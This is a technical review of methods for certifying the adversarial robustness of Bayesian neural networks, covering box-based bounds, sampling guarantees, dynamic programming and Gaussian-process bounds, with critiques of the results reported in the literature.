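Neither property implies the other. Suppose there are two classes, $T$ contains three inputs, and the posterior contains three equally probable networks. The table gives the probability of the correct class.

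| | Input a | Input b | Input c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Network 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Network 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Each network fails at one input, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0, but the averaged decision is correct at all three inputs. If two of the networks instead give the correct class a probability of 0.55 everywhere and the third gives it 0.1, then $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 2/3, but the average is 0.4 and the decision is wrong. The claim that averaging protects a BNN is therefore about decision robustness.

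### Adding up safe weights

$P_{\text{safe}}$ equals the posterior probability of the set of weights that make the network safe. Nobody can compute that set exactly for a realistic network, but any part of it gives a lower bound. Wicker and colleagues search for box-shaped parts:

1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior and build a box around it by letting each weight vary by a fixed number of standard deviations.
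2. Compute limits on the network's outputs that hold for all weights in the box and all inputs in $T$.
3. If the limits rule out every wrong class, count the box as safe.
4. Repeat, then add up the posterior probabilities of the safe boxes, correcting for overlaps.

An upper bound comes from boxes in which every network fails somewhere in $T$. Their total probability is subtracted from 1.

The simplest way to carry out step 2 is interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound for each unit, layer by layer. If an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its weight between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 0.36 and 0.66. Adding up the bounds of all the products gives bounds for the next unit. Linear bound propagation instead uses linear functions of the inputs and weights as bounds, which are usually tighter but take longer to compute.

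Mean-field VI treats the weights as independent, so the probability of a box of weights is the product of the probabilities of the intervals that form its sides. HMC represents the posterior as a list of samples, so each box is a single point and the certificate applies to the stored samples rather than the exact posterior.

For decision robustness, the boxes $J_i$ need not be safe. The method finds the lowest probability that any network in a box gives the correct class $c$ at any input, and averages these minima:

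$$\min_{x \in T} p(c \mid x, D) \;\ge\; \sum_i P(J_i) \min_{x \in T,\; w \in J_i} p(c \mid x, w)$$

Weights outside the boxes contribute 0 to the lower bound on the probability of class $c$. The decision is certified if this bound exceeds the upper bound for every other class.

### Why the bounds are loose

Every multiplication by an uncertain weight widens the limits. In the example above, the interval was 0.2 wide for the input and 0.3 wide for the product. Multiplying by a second weight with the same range increases the width to 0.4. The bounds are therefore looser for deeper networks. They are also looser when the posterior variance is higher, because a box must then be larger to hold the same probability.

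Interval propagation also ignores relations between units. If two units always have equal values between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic allows anything from −1 to 1. More of these relations are lost in wider layers, which have more units.

A separate problem is that the probability of a fixed-size box shrinks exponentially with the number of weights, as Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) point out in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*. An interval of three standard deviations on either side of the mean holds 99.7% of one weight's distribution, but a box with such sides for 1,000 independent weights holds only about 7% of the posterior. An MNIST network with 128 hidden units has about 100,000 weights, so a box would have to extend 4.5 standard deviations in every direction to hold half the posterior. Adding more boxes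 helps little, because exponentially many would be needed.

The decision bound can also be loose because it takes the minimum separately in each box, and the worst input may differ from box to box. In the table of three networks, each network's minimum is 0.3, so the bound would be 0.3 even with boxes shrunk to points, although the average never falls below 0.7. Averaging can make the BNN more robust when its networks fail at different inputs, but this bound does not account for that.

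### Collision avoidance, digits and traffic signs

Wicker and colleagues report certificates for BNNs trained with VI on three classification tasks.

| Task | Network | Input region | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 BNNs with 125 hidden units each | 1.8 million regions covering the input space | 74% safe, 21% unsafe, 6% undecided |
| MNIST | 128 hidden units | Radius 0.075 | Correct decision certified on average over 1,000 images |
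| Two kinds of traffic sign | Convolutional, 471,000 parameters | Radius 2/255 | 53.8% of 250 images certified correct |

The collision-avoidance networks advise an aircraft on whether and how sharply to turn. A region counted as safe if $P_{\text{safe}}$ was above 0.98, unsafe if it was below 0.05, and undecided otherwise. The system's accuracy was 92%, so Wicker and colleagues infer that about 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust. That figure may be too high because some undecided regions could be robust.

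The MNIST radius is a quarter of the usual 0.3. The MNIST and traffic-sign networks had also been trained specifically for robustness. That training reduced the traffic-sign network's accuracy from 98% to 72%, but none of its images could be certified without it.

The same bounds can certify that a BNN stays uncertain. If the upper bound for every class is below a threshold, no attack within the radius can raise the BNN's confidence above it. For FashionMNIST images shown to the MNIST network, Wicker and colleagues report that no change of up to 0.06 per pixel could raise the confidence above 0.4. For changes of up to 0.10, they could give no guarantee. On traffic signs, they certified uncertainty for 398 of 400 images of random noise.

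However, the stated settings cannot produce these figures. The collision-avoidance runs used five boxes extending 2.5 standard deviations on either side. Even for a network with only 1,000 weights, each box would hold less than 0.0004% of the posterior, so five are far too few to prove that $P_{\text{safe}}$ exceeds 0.98. The gap is wider for the other two tasks, which used five and three boxes for far larger networks. A decision bound for the correct class also can't exceed the total probability of the boxes. The runs must have used different settings, or the code computed the probabilities differently from the published formula. The figures need recomputing before anyone relies on them.

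This problem does not affect HMC, because its boxes are single points. On collision avoidance, HMC had a higher average lower bound for the correct decision than VI, which Wicker and colleagues take as further evidence that HMC is more robust. But the two networks had different priors, and only the VI bound had to cover boxes of weights, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in how tight the bounds were.

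### Boxes that grow

Batten and colleagues found a coding error in the 2020 version of the box method. The code merged the boxes' intervals for each weight separately and then multiplied the results. Suppose there are two weights, and one box covers the lower half of both distributions while another covers the upper half of both. Each box holds a quarter of the posterior, so the correct total is one half, but the faulty code returns 1 because the merged intervals cover each weight's whole range. Batten and colleagues corrected the error before making their own comparisons, but did not report whether the 2023 code has the same error.

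Their method starts with a small box around each sample and enlarges it until the bounds no longer prove it safe. A second version uses the gradient with respect to the weights to extend the box further in directions that do not risk changing the correct prediction. The table gives the average certified lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ for all three methods under the same computation limits.

| Dataset | Hidden layers | Radius | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Growing boxes with gradient |
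|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| MNIST | 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| MNIST | 2 × 50 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| MNIST | 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| MNIST | 2 × 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

Growing the boxes more than doubled the bound for the networks with one hidden layer, but still gave no useful bound for the largest MNIST network. The CIFAR-10 row uses a radius of 0, so the attacker cannot change the image and the row only bounds how many sampled networks classify the original image correctly.

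Most of these posteriors were also extremely narrow. The MNIST networks taken from the 2020 work had standard deviations of about $10^{-5}$ per weight, so their samples were almost identical. Batten and colleagues trained the 2 × 50 network with a broader posterior, with standard deviations of about $10^{-3}$.

### Guarantees from sampling

Drawing individual networks avoids the problem of filling weight space with boxes. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, sample networks from the posterior, check whether each is safe, and use the share of safe networks to estimate $P_{\text{safe}}$. For the estimate to be off by more than $\theta$ with probability at most $\gamma$, it is enough to draw

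$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2} \ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

networks. With $\theta = \gamma = 0.075$, as in their experiments, that is 292 networks, however many weights each has. Fewer are enough when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. The guarantee is statistical, so there is a small chance that the estimate is wrong by more than the stated amount.

Estimating $P_{\text{safe}}$ still requires verifying each sampled network. Cardelli and colleagues used a formal verifier only for distinguishing 1s from 7s, and only for changes to a small part of the image. For all ten digits and for traffic signs, they used the FGSM and PGD attacks instead. A network that withstands these attacks counts as safe even if a stronger attack would break it, so these results may overestimate $P_{\text{safe}}$.

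In the formally verified test, the estimated robustness of Monte Carlo dropout dropped abruptly from 1 to 0 as the allowed input change grew or the tolerated output change shrank. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference, it changed gradually. Cardelli and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian neural network trained with dropout behaved almost like a single network.

### Bounding the average directly

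A method for decision robustness should bound the average itself, not average the worst cases of separate boxes. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, do this by dynamic programming, which splits the calculation into one step per layer. Let $V_K(z)$ be the expected class probabilities when the last hidden layer has values $z$. Working backwards,

$$V_{k-1}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{W_{k-1}}\big[V_k(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{k-1} z))\big]$$

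where $W_{k-1}$ contains the weights leading from layer $k-1$ to layer $k$, biases included. Once the recursion reaches the input, $V_0(x)$ is exactly the BNN's prediction, provided that the weights of different layers are independent.

Each step averages over one layer only. With Gaussian weights, the sum entering a ReLU unit is Gaussian with some mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the unit's average output is

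$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and its cumulative distribution. Adams and colleagues bound such expressions above and below with linear pieces and carry the bounds back to the input. Because the averaging takes place inside the bound, opposite effects in different networks can partly cancel. The bounds also cover the full range of the Gaussian weights.

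The table gives the largest radius at which the method could certify the decision, averaged over 100 test images.

| Hidden layers | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 0.0150 | 0.0128 |
| 1 × 512 | 0.0131 | 0.0092 |
| 2 × 256 | 0.0049 | 0.0032 |
| 3 × 64 | 0.0032 | 0.0015 |

The standard attack radii for these datasets are 0.3 and 0.1, between 8 and 94 times larger than the certified radii. For two small convolutional BNNs on CIFAR-10, the certified radii were 0.00007 and 0.00011. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adjacent levels in an 8-bit image differ by 1/255, or about 0.004, so the CIFAR-10 certificates cover no 8-bit image except the original.

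Adams and colleagues compared their method, BNN-DP, with one that Berrada and colleagues published in 2021. The older method requires weights with a limited range, so Adams and colleagues had to cut off each Gaussian weight distribution at three or five standard deviations. For a network with two hidden layers of 48 units, cutting at three standard deviations keeps only 0.1% of the posterior, so the bounds do not hold for the actual BNN. Even so, BNN-DP certified larger radii for every fully connected network. The older method certified slightly larger radii for the convolutional networks, but only for the truncated posterior.

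GPs are easier to certify because their predictions have explicit formulas and there is no weight space to search. Patane and colleagues developed formal bounds for them in 2022. A crude bound for regression shows why this is feasible. The posterior mean is $\sum_i a_i K(x, x_i)$, so over the region $T$ it is at least

$$\sum_{a_i > 0} a_i \min_{x \in T} K(x, x_i) + \sum_{a_i < 0} a_i \max_{x \in T} K(x, x_i)$$

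For an RBF kernel, each minimum and maximum depends only on the largest and smallest distances between $x_i$ and the region. These bounds apply to infinitely wide BNNs, but Cardelli and colleagues note that they are approximate for a finite BNN, with an error that nobody can compute.

### Training for certified robustness

The robust training behind the MNIST and traffic-sign certificates comes from a 2021 paper by Wicker and colleagues, *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*. It builds worst-case bounds into the likelihood, so a network's posterior weight depends on how it might classify altered training images as well as the originals. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025), which adapts the same general idea to variational autoencoders, describes this kind of training as drawing ordinary networks from the BNN and applying interval bound propagation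 to each.

In 2021, Lechner and colleagues searched for safe sets of weights and changed the posterior so that only safe weights had any probability. Their BNNs controlled systems that run indefinitely, where one unsafe output could cause a failure much later.

Feng and colleagues found faulty attack code behind several reports of robust BNNs, but those faults don't undermine certificates computed from bounds. An attack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy and a certificate gives a lower limit, so correcting a weak attack lowers the upper limit without changing the lower one. Wicker and colleagues can also use attacks to tighten their upper bounds on $P_{\text{safe}}$, but a weak attack would only make those bounds looser. Errors in the bound calculation are far more serious because they can make a certificate false.

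### One posterior at a time

A sound certificate rules out every attack within its radius, but only for one trained posterior and one input. With variational inference, the certificate applies to the fitted Gaussians, even if they match the exact posterior poorly. It therefore can't support a claim about Bayesian inference in general. A failure to certify is not evidence of vulnerability, because the bounds may be loose.

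The BNNs that are easiest to certify also tend to be the least useful for judging whether averaging over the posterior improves robustness. Box methods work best with narrow posteriors, and a BNN becomes more like a single network as its posterior narrows. Its certified robustness may then not come from the posterior at all. Robust training, which ordinary networks can also use, is another possible source.

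None of these studies certifies BNNs and ordinary networks with the same design, training and radius, using bounds of similar tightness, so they can't isolate the effect of the posterior. The certified radii are also far below the standard ones, as Feng and colleagues note for certified defences generally. The certificates therefore don't contradict the successful attacks on BNNs at larger radii.
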